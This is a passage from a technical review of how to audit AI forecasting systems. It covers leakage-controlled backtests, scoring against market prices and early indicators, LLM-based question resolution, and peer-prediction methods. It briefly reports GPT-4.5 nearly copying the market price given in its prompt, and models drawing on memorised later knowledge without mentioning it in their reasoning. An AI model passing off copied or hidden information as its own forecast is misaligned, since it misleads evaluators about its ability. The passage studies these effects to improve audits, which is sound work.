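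*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) builds its archive from Reddit, where people discuss many events before they happen. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses news articles and has agents forecast each event on several dates. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays three months of news day by day, so agents can revise their forecasts and learn from questions as they resolve. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes FABench, which combines a news archive with screened pages from the live web. For ForecastGym, Tao and colleagues recorded what four commercial search services returned while the questions were still open.

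| Environment | Questions | What agents can search | Leakage control | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindcast | 216 from Polymarket | 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments | Only posts from before the forecast date | Search improved the Brier scores of 8 of 9 models |
| Forecast-Dojo | 230 Polymarket events for testing | 18.8 million news articles | Date filter on a fixed archive | Search helped all 12 models, but all trailed the market |
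| FutureSim | 330 written from Al Jazeera articles | 7.4 million news articles | Archive grows day by day; no web access | The best model's top answer was right 25% of the time |
| FABench | 287 posed at 1 July 2026, of which 33 came from Polymarket | 20.1 million news pages, 684 Wikipedia articles and the live web | Capture dates for the archive; an AI reviewer for web pages | Search helped all 8 models, and the best were level with the market on 54 questions |
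| ForecastGym | 150 from Polymarket and Kalshi | 131,000 search results | Collection before the outcome | All models trailed the market |

To measure what would have happened without the live recording, Tao and colleagues also reran the last searches for 60 settled questions with the services' date filters switched on. The results effectively revealed the outcome for 60% of the questions with the search service Tavily and for 92% with another, Exa. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.137 with the new Tavily results and 0.080 with the Exa results, compared with 0.224 with what Tavily had returned at the time.

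The archives differ in how they date a page. FABench uses the time a crawler captured it, so the text must have existed by then. Forecast-Dojo mainly uses the publication or modification date in an article's metadata. If someone edited the article between that date and its capture without changing the metadata, the archived text could contain later information.

FABench uses an AI reviewer to judge whether each web page was public by the forecast date, without showing it the question or its answer. The reviewer withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. A more thorough review of 3,087 pages by the same kind of reviewer found only 14 that had passed despite disclosing later information. Both reviews could miss the same leaks, but searching the archive alone gave agents about four fifths of the improvement they got from searching the archive and the web together. Web leaks can therefore explain only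 a small part of the improvement.

### What the cleaner tests found

Search improved forecasts for nearly every model in these tests, even though the models couldn't access later information. In Chi and colleagues' work, which also used a dated archive, search raised average accuracy across six models from 58.7% to 68.8%. So at least part of the benefit that researchers had reported from leakier backtests was real.

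But search can also make forecasts worse. In Hindcast, it hurt most on entertainment questions, nearly all of which were about whether a song would reach number one on the Billboard chart. Nearly all of these questions resolved No, and models without search usually predicted No. With search, they found fans' enthusiasm on Reddit and treated it as evidence for Yes.

Results differ on whether AI systems have caught up with prediction markets. On 54 FABench questions that also had a Polymarket price, six models scored between 1.8 points below and 2.7 points above the market on the Brier Index. In Forecast-Dojo, the best model had a Brier score of 0.546 and the market 0.498, where lower is better. These scores are higher than usual because they add up the errors over all of a question's possible answers. FABench included newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which may explain part of the difference.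 But 54 questions are too few to establish a lead of two or three points, and some models' scores leave out political questions they declined to answer. Forecast-Dojo's larger sample is stronger evidence that the models it tested trailed the market.

Wang and colleagues also report each model's expected calibration error, which is the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies over ten bins. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differed by at most one point in accuracy, but their calibration errors were 0.058 and 0.110, respectively. With 287 questions spread evenly over the bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an error of about 0.06 by chance. GPT-6 Astra's error is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, while Claude Opus 5.5's is probably too large to be chance.

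FutureSim's questions are harder because agents have to come up with the possible answers themselves. Its score is 1 for full confidence in the right answer, 0 for making no forecast and −1 for full confidence in a wrong one. With their standard software, the open-weight models (models that anyone can download) scored below zero, which is worse than making no forecasts. GPT 5.5 did best but still seems to have been overconfident. Only a quarter of its top answers were right, and it had given at least 50% to 27.4% of the wrong ones. So at most about 55% of the top answers it rated at 50% or higher can have been correct, and those ratings were too high unless most were barely above 50%. Goel and colleagues take the 27.4% figure as a sign of overconfidence, but it isn't enough by itself, because even a calibrated forecaster is sometimes wrong at 50% or more.

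In ForecastGym, the models' average forecast matched the market in calibration but had only about half its discrimination, even though Tao and colleagues report that it was spread over the probability scale as widely as the market price. If both had been perfectly calibrated, equal spread would have meant equal discrimination, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster's discrimination equals the variance of its forecasts. The most likely explanation is that the models were slightly overconfident and the market slightly too cautious. Calibration error squares each gap between forecast and observed frequency, so it is the same for either kind of error. With only 144 scored questions, chance could also account for some of the difference in discrimination.

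Missing information probably explains much of the models' weaker discrimination. For one album, all four search services returned first-week sales projections of at most 46,000. The market put the chance of sales above 50,000 at 99%, and the album sold 61,000. Tao and colleagues had a language model examine the cases where the forecasters trailed the market most. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the searches missed as to evidence the forecasters misread. But the model had access to the outcomes, which can make a minor fact look decisive.

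### Clean evidence but biased questions

A frozen archive does not help if the outcomes influenced which questions got into the test. Ye and colleagues kept only the Hindcast markets where earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won. A model whose forecasts follow whatever the posts say will look better calibrated on such a set than in live use, where the posts are sometimes wrong.

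They also balanced the outcomes, raising the share of resolved markets that ended in Yes from 17% in the original pool to 49% in the final set. A system that gave every market a 17% chance of Yes would have been perfectly calibrated on the original pool, but its forecasts would look 32 points too low on the final set.

For Forecast-Dojo, Ye and colleagues dropped events where the market was already nearly certain of the answer that proved correct, but events where it was nearly certain and wrong could stay in. This makes the market, and any model that agreed with it, look overconfident at the extremes. All test events also had to open and close within three months. A market that closed as soon as its event happened could enter the set, while a similar market that was still open could not. This is another case of surprisingly-early bias.

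FutureSim's questions come from articles that report the outcomes, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of FABench's questions also came from writers who could see the outcomes. ForecastGym has the soundest selection because Tao and colleagues chose its questions while they were still open. But they left out markets priced below 10% or above 90%, so their data provide little evidence about how well models forecast events that looked very unlikely or nearly certain at the start.

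### Filtering the reasoning claim by claim

Some questions have no archive, so the tester has to use ordinary search. Zhang and colleagues built TimeSPEC for these cases. It checks a model's reasoning before accepting its forecast. The model searches the web and drafts a forecast with its reasons. A supervising model then dates each claim and removes any from after the forecast date. If it removes any, the model searches again and writes new reasons, which go through the same check. The final forecast may use only the question and the approved claims.

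TimeSPEC cut the leaked share of three models' reasoning, weighted by its influence on the forecast, by 83% to 89% on 1,942 questions from before the models' cutoffs. For Qwen3.5-35B, that share fell from 13.1% to 1.8%, but its Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. The other two models' scores worsened by 0.004 or less. TimeSPEC also requires many more model calls and searches than an ordinary forecast.

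The loss of accuracy varied much more across three special tasks:

| Task for Qwen3.5-35B | Leaked share with ordinary search | Leaked share with TimeSPEC | Performance with ordinary search | Performance with TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking shares by returns from December 2019 to June 2020 | 73.3% | 12.2% | 0.724 | 0.613 |
| Estimating basketball players' salaries | 61.7% | 12.8% | 0.889 | 0.695 |
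| Predicting US Supreme Court rulings | 32.5% | 5.9% | 0.835 | 0.818 |

Each task has its own performance measure, with 1 as the best score. Zhang and colleagues attribute all of each drop to leakage. This is plausible for the shares, since nobody in December 2019 could have foreseen the pandemic. But TimeSPEC also removes some legitimate evidence. For example, it treats a claim dated only "2023" as if it had become public on the last day of that year. Some of the drop may therefore come from losing legitimate evidence.

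TimeSPEC also protects less well against the model's own memory than against leaked web pages. The same model writes the final forecast, and Li and colleagues found that models can use later knowledge without mentioning it in their reasoning. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on the share rankings, so a score of 0.613 is suspiciously good for a forecast made before the pandemic. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method blocks leaked knowledge but doesn't remove it from the model.

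### Models trained only on old text

Other researchers avoid the memory problem by training a model only on text from before a fixed date. Zhang and colleagues mention Time Machine GPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT as examples. If the training texts are dated correctly, these models cannot have memorized later events. They still need a clean archive if they search.

Each new cutoff date requires another training run, which produces a different model from the one under audit. Zhang and Stadie point out that a clean version of a leading model would need a cutoff before every test question, which would make it too out of date to stand in for the original. Date-limited models are more useful for checking a test than for auditing a commercial system. For instance, if one does surprisingly well on a backtest, its search results or the questions are probably leaking information about the outcomes.

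### How far ahead a clean backtest can reach

A fully clean backtest of an existing model can use only questions that opened after its training cutoff and have since resolved. An auditor who tests GPT-5.5 in October 2026 has about ten months of events after its December 2025 cutoff, so the test can't include forecasts made more than about ten months ahead. In practice, the horizons are much shorter. The median Hindcast question closed 23 days after the forecast date, and ForecastGym uses only questions due within two weeks.

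Wang and colleagues designed FABench's software to write a new set of questions for any date their news archive covers, because a set no longer tests forecasting once models train on later data. This makes it quicker to test a new model, but forecasts still can't be scored until the outcomes are known.

Only date-limited models can already be tested cleanly on questions that span decades. Ye and colleagues mention Talkie, a "vintage" language model whose training text ends in 1930. A tester could ask it about the 1940s or the 1960s and score the answers immediately. The results would show how a model with Talkie's training and abilities handles long horizons, but current systems differ from it in both. A current system's own ten-year forecasts can't be tested cleanly until ten years after its training cutoff.

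## Market prices, early indicators and automated judges as substitutes for outcomes

An auditor who can't wait years for long-range forecasts to resolve has to use a proxy resolution, which means scoring them against something already available. Prediction-market prices are the most common choice. Auditors can also use early indicators of where events are heading, or have a language model look up and judge whether something has happened.

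### When a market price can replace the outcome

ForecastBench originally gave forecasts on open market questions provisional scores by comparing them with the previous day's crowd forecast. Karger and colleagues justified this by arguing that crowd forecasts tend towards the right answer as a question nears resolution. The rule also let them score every market question instead of only the resolved ones, which avoids surprisingly-early bias.

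Let p be the forecast, q the true probability and m the market price. The expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and the second term is the same for every forecaster. The provisional score is (p − m)². If the market price equals the true probability, the two scores rank forecasters in the same order.

Provisional scores based on market prices still differ in size from final scores based on outcomes. If the true probability and the price are both 70%, a forecast of 70% gets a provisional score of 0, but its expected Brier score when the question resolves is 0.21. A system with many open questions will therefore look better than an equally good one whose questions have mostly resolved, so an auditor shouldn't average the two kinds of score together.

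If the price moves between the forecast and the audit only on news that nobody could have predicted, the later price m will on average equal q, and the expected provisional score is (p − q)² + Var(m). The variance Var(m) is also the same for every forecaster. It grows from zero to q(1 − q) by the time the question resolves, so the provisional score gradually becomes the Brier score.

But market prices can be wrong. Suppose the true probability is 70%, the market price is 80%, and two systems forecast 90% and 60%. Their provisional scores, the squared differences from the market price, are 0.01 and 0.04, so the 90% forecast looks better. Their expected Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.22, so the 60% forecast is better. Scoring against the market favors the worse forecast whenever the midpoint of the two forecasts, here 75%, lies between the price and the true probability. This seldom happens if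 the price is only slightly off and both forecasts are on the same side of it. It is a real risk when strong forecasters are close to the market price but on opposite sides of it.

To check calibration against market prices, an auditor would compare the average forecast in each bin with the average market price for the same questions. This penalises a system for being more accurate than the market. Suppose a system gives 90% to a hundred events, the market averages 80% on them, and 90 happen. The system was perfectly calibrated, but the comparison shows it as overconfident by ten points. A system that just copies the market price would appear perfectly calibrated regardless of the outcomes.

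### ForecastBench's current rule

FRI now measures the difficulty of a market question by the market's own Brier score and subtracts that from the forecaster's score, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?*. If a model's forecast was 80%, the market price was 70%, and the event happened, the model gets 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. Zero means the model did as well as the market, and a negative number means it did better. For market questions, this removes the need for a reference model whose knowledge may go out of date.

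The subtraction requires an outcome, and ForecastBench no longer seems to use the provisional scores. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post based on ForecastBench's public code and data, Dominus (2026) calculated the superforecasters' market score from their 57 resolved questions alone. The result was 75.58 on the Brier Index, which rounds to the published figure of 75.6.

If open questions no longer count, surprisingly-early bias can return, because subtracting the market's score removes only the part of the bias that the market and the forecaster share. For example, if a ten-year question resolves Yes after a year, a forecaster who gave it 50% scores 0.24 better than a market price of 30%. The No resolutions that would offset such gains come years later.

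### Copying the price

A model with access to the market price can match it without forecasting anything. Paleka and colleagues warned that this makes comparisons between AI systems and markets circular, and that a system could get a perfect score on ForecastBench's open questions just by looking up the crowd forecast.

By October 2025, some models were nearly copying market prices. ForecastBench's tournament prompts include the market price from about ten days before the forecast due date, and GPT-4.5 led all AI systems on market questions even though newer models had joined. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the price. A calibration curve for those forecasts would mostly measure the market's calibration.

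Dominus compared 527 sets of entrants' forecasts with the market, using data up to 11 August 2026. Each set had at least 50 resolved market questions. After correction for multiple testing, 442 sets were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

Dominus describes this as losing to "the price they were handed", but that overstates it. The test uses ForecastBench's adjusted scores, which rest on the price on the due date. The price in the prompts is ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0843 against 0.0767 over 3,175 questions. An entrant that copied the price in its prompt would therefore be expected to lose to the due-date price by about 0.008, and with enough questions it would count among the 442. Comparing the published scores with what a copier would get is fairer on this point, although it involves no significance test:

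| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| FRI's own baseline models, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price in the prompt (median) | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.93 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than 70.93, so most entrants would have done at least as well by submitting the number they were given. Dominus says nobody could reach 72.26 by copying because no participant saw the due-date price. That is doubtful for systems with web access because, as Bastani and colleagues point out, they can look up the current price when they submit.

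Cassi's system beat the due-date price by 0.0220 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus considers it fair to read both results uncorrected because other people had singled out these forecasters beforehand. That argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human comparison since 2024. It is weaker for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out in July for its high score on the same leaderboard, and luck on those questions may have contributed to that score. The superforecasters' questions also come from a single round, so one surprise, such as an election result, could have affected many of them at once.

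The superforecasters also had the market prices. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their score and Cassi's both measure what the forecaster added to a known price, so neither shows how well the forecaster would predict an event with no market.

A forecaster can closely match the market without copying it. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of a market price. But about half of the market questions have prices below 5% or above 95%, where a forecaster working independently would often end up close to the market.

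### Measuring what a forecaster adds

Paleka and colleagues propose that benchmarks measure a system's edge over the crowd. The simplest way is to subtract the market's score from the system's, as ForecastBench does. But this subtracts the same amount from every forecaster who answered the same questions, so their ranking doesn't change. A system that copies the market price still ranks above any forecaster with a worse Brier score, even one who knows something the market doesn't.

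For example, suppose the market puts 100 events at 50% and 50 of them happen. A forecaster who copies the market gets a Brier score of 0.25. A second forecaster gives 95% to half of the events and 5% to the other half, and 30 of the first group and 20 of the second happen. This forecaster is badly overconfident and scores 0.3625, which is worse. But the forecasts separate events that happen 60% of the time from events that happen 40% of the time, which the market prices did not. Someone who noticed this could forecast 60% and 40% instead and score 0.24, better than the market.

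Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) measures this kind of contribution. It fits a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the market price alone, then adds the AI system's forecast and records how much the average logarithmic score improves. In the example, adding the copier's forecast does not improve the score, while adding the overconfident forecaster's improves it by 0.02. Over 25 ForecastBench rounds and about 371,000 forecasts, the AI models improved the score by about 0.001, with no upward trend between 2024 and 2026. The superforecasters improved it by about 0.09 in the one round with human data.

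For questions that otherwise look like toss-ups, 0.001 is like separating events that happen 52% of the time from events that happen 48% of the time, and 0.09 is like separating 71% from 29%. The human figure is uncertain because it comes from 23 people and 56 questions. The AI figure mainly covers models that FRI runs with standard prompts, and outside systems that do their own research seemed to add somewhat more. Vaticinus Research also develops forecasting systems, so it has an interest in how people measure them. Still, its result fits Dominus's finding that FRI's own models do worse than the price in their prompts.

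This score is higher for more informative forecasts but does not measure calibration, as the overconfident forecaster in the example shows. An auditor who uses it still needs outcomes and a calibration curve.

### How the published index moved without new forecasts

The superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026, a figure Good Judgment cited, to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts since July 2024. Dominus calculates that their score relative to the market stayed at −0.0173 throughout.

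The change comes from how FRI converts that score into an index. The software adds the market's average Brier score over all resolved questions, which gives roughly an ordinary Brier score, and then applies the index's square-root formula. In April the market's average was about 0.056, so the superforecasters' adjusted score was 0.039 and their index was 80.3. By August the market's average had risen to 0.077 as the resolved questions became harder for it, so the superforecasters' adjusted score rose to 0.060 and their index fell to 75.6.

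Index values from different dates are therefore not comparable, and they don't give raw Brier scores. The superforecasters' raw score on their 57 resolved questions was 0.083, more than twice the 0.039 underlying their April index, so an auditor can't use the index to put an upper bound on a forecaster's calibration error.

Cassi ranks ahead of the superforecasters because it beat the market by more on the questions it answered, not because of the drift. Everyone's score on a given day includes the same average, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* notes that converting Brier scores to the index leaves the ranking unchanged.

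That comparison still assumes that a forecaster's margin over the market doesn't depend on how hard the questions are, but Dominus found that it does. When the market's squared error on a question is higher by 0.3, the average forecaster's is higher by only about 0.2, so hard questions make a forecaster look better relative to the market. Adjusting the superforecasters' score for their mix of questions changes it only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, but the effect could be larger for a system tested mainly on uncertain events.

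### Early indicators

Many long-range questions have no liquid market, so an auditor may use an early indicator instead. Suppose a system forecasts in 2026 whether each of several countries will halve its carbon emissions by 2036. By 2027 the auditor knows which countries have cut emissions by at least 5%. If 60% of countries that make such a cut go on to halve their emissions, and 10% of the others do, the auditor can use 60% as the provisional outcome for the first group and 10% for the second, and score each forecast by its squared distance from that figure.

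These percentages work like a market price, so they have to be accurate. The auditor can estimate them only from countries that started at least ten years ago, and must assume that the link between early and later cuts has stayed the same. A new technology or a change in climate policy could weaken that link, and first-year data would not show this.

The indicator must also capture everything the forecaster could know about the outcome. Suppose one third of the countries with early cuts were in recession, and only 20% of these will halve their emissions. The other two thirds closed coal plants, and 80% of these will succeed. The average is still 60%. A forecaster who understands the difference says 20% and 80%, while another says 60% for every country:

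| Forecaster | Score against the indicator | Expected Brier score in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Says 20% or 80%, depending on the cause | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Says 60% for every country | 0 | 0.24 |

The indicator gives the worse forecaster a perfect score and makes the better one look miscalibrated by 40 points on the recession countries and 20 points on the others.

Medicine has a well-known case of a failed indicator. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. A large trial in the late 1980s found that two of these drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but raised the death rate. The heartbeats had predicted deaths among untreated patients, but reducing them with these drugs did not reduce deaths. Emissions could fail as an indicator in a similar way if a government met a first-year target by moving its factories' output abroad.

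Asking the system to forecast the indicator itself is safer. If it gives a 50% chance of an early cut, a 60% chance of success if the cut happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't, its ten-year forecast of success should be 35%. After one year, the auditor can check the 50% against outcomes. The 60% and the 10% remain untested, so a system could be perfectly calibrated about first-year cuts but badly wrong about what follows them.

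When a total can only grow, partial results can settle part of a forecast without any assumption about the future. Suppose a system gives a 40% chance that fewer than a million people will emigrate from a country between 2026 and 2036, and spreads the other 60% over several higher ranges. If the total passes a million in 2029, the correct range must be one of those higher ranges, so the system gave it at most 60%. The final logarithmic score will be at least 0.51 (lower is better), whatever happens in the remaining years. This method can only reveal forecasts that were too low, because a small total in 2029 could still grow.

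### Automated question writing and resolution

Many outcomes occur long before anyone records them as answers to forecasting questions. Bosse and colleagues estimate that checking an answer by hand takes 13 minutes on average, even with help from AI, so checking their 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours. They used language models to write and resolve the questions.

The question writer starts from a news article or a company report. One AI agent searches the web and proposes up to seven rough questions, and another gives each question exact resolution criteria. Other agents then rate its quality, clarity and whether an AI agent will be able to resolve it. A question must get the top rating on all three to pass. About 2,500 starting texts produced 14,073 questions, of which 1,499 remained after rating and removing duplicates.

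Their estimate that about 96% of these questions were sound is imprecise, since the interval for the share that needed annulling runs from 1.1% to 8.4%. Forecasting experts who rated a separate set of 149 questions rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. That figure isn't directly comparable, because an ambiguous question can still get an undisputed answer, but it casts doubt on the claim that the system writes better questions than Metaculus, which has historically annulled about 8%.

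Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro search the web separately to resolve each question. If they disagree, Claude Opus 4.5 also gives a verdict. They disagreed on 131 questions, and Opus sided against the majority on 26% of them. The final answers matched a human expert's on 96 of the 100 questions checked by hand, giving an interval of 1.6% to 9.8% for the error rate.

Agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence that they are right, since they may all make the same mistake. All five annulments came from Opus, which the system consults only when the three Gemini agents disagree. On one question about government grants, Gemini accepted the current version of a web page because its "last updated" date fell in the right period. Opus either concluded that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies from the period, depending on its prompt.

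The hardest questions to resolve required searching a database or concerned events that the press would hardly have covered. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they treated the lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened.

Errors like that turn Yes answers into No and make forecasts look too high. The models that Bosse and colleagues tested had average forecasts between 37% and 42%, while only 29% of the questions resolved Yes. Resolution errors probably explain little of this gap, since the hand check found just one Yes recorded as No and one No recorded as Yes. Many questions asked whether an institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months, and almost none did. A likelier explanation for the gap is that the models gave these announcements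 too much weight.

Another risk is that a model used as both forecaster and judge will misread a question the same way both times, which would make its forecast look right. Gemini 3 Pro resolved the questions in the test and also had the best Brier score, 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5. Such misreadings are unlikely to explain the whole lead. Two of the 100 checked answers were reversed, and if 2% of all answers were, Gemini would have needed to beat GPT-5 by an average of 0.75 on those questions to gain 0.015 overall. An auditor should still choose a judge from a different developer.

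### What wrong answers do to a calibration curve

If a share e of all answers gets reversed at random, a perfectly calibrated forecast of p will appear to come true with frequency

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

With 5% of answers reversed, events forecast at 98% seem to happen 93.2% of the time. The effect is largest for extreme forecasts and disappears at 50%:

| Calibrated forecast | Apparent frequency, 2% of answers reversed | Apparent frequency, 5% of answers reversed |
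|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 78.8% | 77.0% |
| 90% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| 98% | 96.1% | 93.2% |

A perfectly calibrated system therefore looks overconfident. The 2% column is closer to what Bosse and colleagues found, because only two of the four errors in their sample were reversed answers and the other two were missed annulments.

An auditor who knows the error rate e can correct for it by subtracting e from the apparent frequency and dividing by 1 − 2e. But a sample of 100 doesn't determine e precisely enough for forecasts near 0% or 100%. Suppose events forecast at 98% appear to happen 93.2% of the time. If 1.6% of the answers are reversed, the true frequency is 94.6% and the system is overconfident. If 5% are reversed, the true frequency is exactly 98%, which matches the forecast. If 9.8% are reversed, the formula gives an impossible 103.7%. The auditor should check by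 hand most of the cases where a very confident forecast appears to have failed, and also a random sample of the apparent successes, to avoid correcting errors in only one direction.

Wrong answers can also reverse the ranking of forecasts. When the true probability is 98% and 5% of answers are reversed, the forecast with the best expected Brier score is 93.2%, and a forecast of 90% beats one of 98%. For the logarithmic score, Paleka and colleagues calculate the upper and lower limits on forecasts that give the best expected score, assuming true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 5% of answers reversed, these limits are 9.1% and 90.9%, and any forecast outside them is moved to the nearer limit. A system tuned to score well on answers with this error rate would stop forecasting 1% or 99%, even where those forecasts were right.

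Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions wrongly or controversially, so an auditor should also check a sample of the official answers from forecasting platforms.

### Training on a substitute

A substitute for outcomes can also supply the answers used in training. Market prices are tempting for this because they are available at once and carry less random noise than a single Yes or No. A model trained to minimise its squared distance from market prices will learn to predict the price. It does best by copying the price if it can see it, and otherwise it will learn what traders usually believe, including their mistakes. If a market gives 5% to long shots that happen 2% of the time, the model will learn to forecast 5%, and an audit against the same market will find no error.

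Models trained on other substitutes would learn their flaws in the same way. A model trained on the emissions indicator would learn to forecast 60% for countries in recession whose real chance is 20%. A model trained on answers with 5% reversed would learn to forecast 93.2% when the correct forecast is 98%.

ForecastBench gives only indirect evidence on how much this matters in practice. GPT-4.5 copied prices from its prompt, so a model may rely on prices without being trained on them. FRI also ran its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus found that adding the price improved the Brier Index in 29 of 30 runs, by a median of 15.66 points. A direct test would train one copy of a model on market prices and another on outcomes, then compare them on later questions without showing either one a price.

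Training on real outcomes avoids the market's mistakes but creates a timing problem. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model trained on a series of past events carries knowledge of the earlier ones into its forecasts of the later ones. Sorting the events by date keeps the model from learning from events later than the one it is forecasting, but limits its training to short horizons. An auditor therefore needs to know what data the developer trained the system on, and should reserve for the audit some resolved questions that were not used in training, preferably including some where the market was wrong and some where it was right.

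## Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Some questions, such as what an untried policy would have changed or whether humanity will go extinct, will never have an answer that an auditor can use. An auditor can still compare an AI system's forecast with those of other informed forecasters. Economists and computer scientists have designed several scoring methods for such comparisons, which reward honest answers only under certain conditions.

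### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with strong track records, split them into two groups that can't communicate, and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly, each person's best prediction of its median is their own best estimate of the truth.

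The groups could also settle on a low-effort answer. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The low-effort equilibria disappear if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work and all three expect serious work to lead to the same number.

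To test the method, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, such as the oil price and new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned people to three groups. The first competed for prizes based on the outcomes, the second competed for prizes based on closeness to a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the third was a control group whose prizes were drawn by lot. The median standardised error was −0.53 in the first group, −0.52 in the second and −0.34 in the control group (lower is better). The first two groups did not differ significantly, and both clearly beat the control group.

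Those errors concern only each person's middle estimate. On a measure using all five percentiles, people scored on outcomes did slightly better than those scored against the panel (−0.61 versus −0.51, p = 0.03). But this measure adds up the squared distances between the percentiles and the outcome, so it favours narrow ranges even when they are too narrow, and doesn't test calibration. The panel was also competing for prizes based on outcomes, so people scored against it were predicting forecasters who had a reason to be accurate. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when nobody's score depends on an outcome.

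The second study came closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 with no new policies and under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams' rankings of the policies by expected lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. For the 25th percentile of the forecasts, which matters more for calibration, the correlation was 0.60.

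Forecasts of the death toll without new policies could be checked roughly against actual deaths. The combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. The 2020 toll was near the forecasters' 75th percentile, so that miss alone is unremarkable. But both forecasts were too low, and the teams' agreement about policies did not indicate that they would be. The teams could draw on the same epidemiological models and news stories, so they could easily make the same mistake without communicating.

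### Why honesty can pay, and empty agreement can pay more

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005. It uses one person's report to predict another's and scores the prediction. Suppose Ada and Ben study separate evidence about an event that has a 50% chance of happening. Each person's evidence points to the right answer 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If Ada's evidence points to Yes, the chance that Ben's does too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%.

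The organiser has to know these figures. When Ada reports Yes, the organiser enters a 68% forecast for her that Ben will also report Yes. When she reports No, the organiser enters 32%. Ada's score is the expected Brier score of that forecast, shown here for the case where her evidence points to Yes:

| Ben's behaviour | Ada reports Yes | Ada reports No |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.218 | 0.347 |
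| Always reports Yes | 0.102 | 0.462 |

If Ben reports honestly, Ada gets a better (lower) score by reporting honestly too. If Ben always reports Yes, Ada should always report Yes, whatever her evidence. Both arrangements are equilibria, but Ada and Ben both score better in the second, which reveals nothing about the event. The most common remedy, according to *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023), is to compare reports across many similar questions, so that giving the same answer every time scores worse than reporting honestly.

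Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't require the organiser to know the 50% and the 80%. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares, so answers that are more common than predicted earn points. Accurate predictions also raise a person's score.

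Suppose a large group has evidence like Ada's, everyone answers honestly, and the event will happen. Then 80% answer Yes, but the average predicted share is only about 58%, because the people whose evidence points to No expect fewer Yes answers. Each Yes scores 0.31 and each No scores −0.62. Someone whose evidence points to Yes can't be sure that the event will happen, but their expected score is 0.13 if they answer honestly and −0.43 if they answer No. If everyone answers Yes and predicts that everyone else will, Yes is no more common than predicted, so each answer scores zero.

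### Markets that settle on their last forecast

Srinivasan and colleagues designed their self-resolving market to also combine what people know into a single probability. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance, say 5%, of closing. When it closes, the last forecast is used in place of the outcome.

Each forecaster is paid for improving on the previous forecast. If someone moves the probability from 50% to 70% and the last forecast is 90%, the payment is 0.9 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.25. If the last forecast is 40%, the forecaster loses about 0.17. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing.

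The last few forecasters get a flat fee, because someone close to the end could profit by misleading the person whose forecast settles the market. Earlier forecasters have less influence on the last forecast because many people add their own information in between.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium under these assumptions:

- All forecasters are rational, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and don't mind risk, and they all know this about one another.
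- They start from the same beliefs about how the evidence relates to the outcome, and know that they do.
- Different pieces of private evidence lead to different probabilities, so a forecast reveals the evidence behind it.
- Once the outcome is given, one forecaster's evidence says nothing further about another's.
- There are enough informed forecasters to separate those being scored from the end of the market.

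Ordinary prediction markets also need most of these assumptions to guarantee honest reporting. But if their traders share a mistake, the outcome eventually reveals it, whereas a self-resolving market would pay them for making it.

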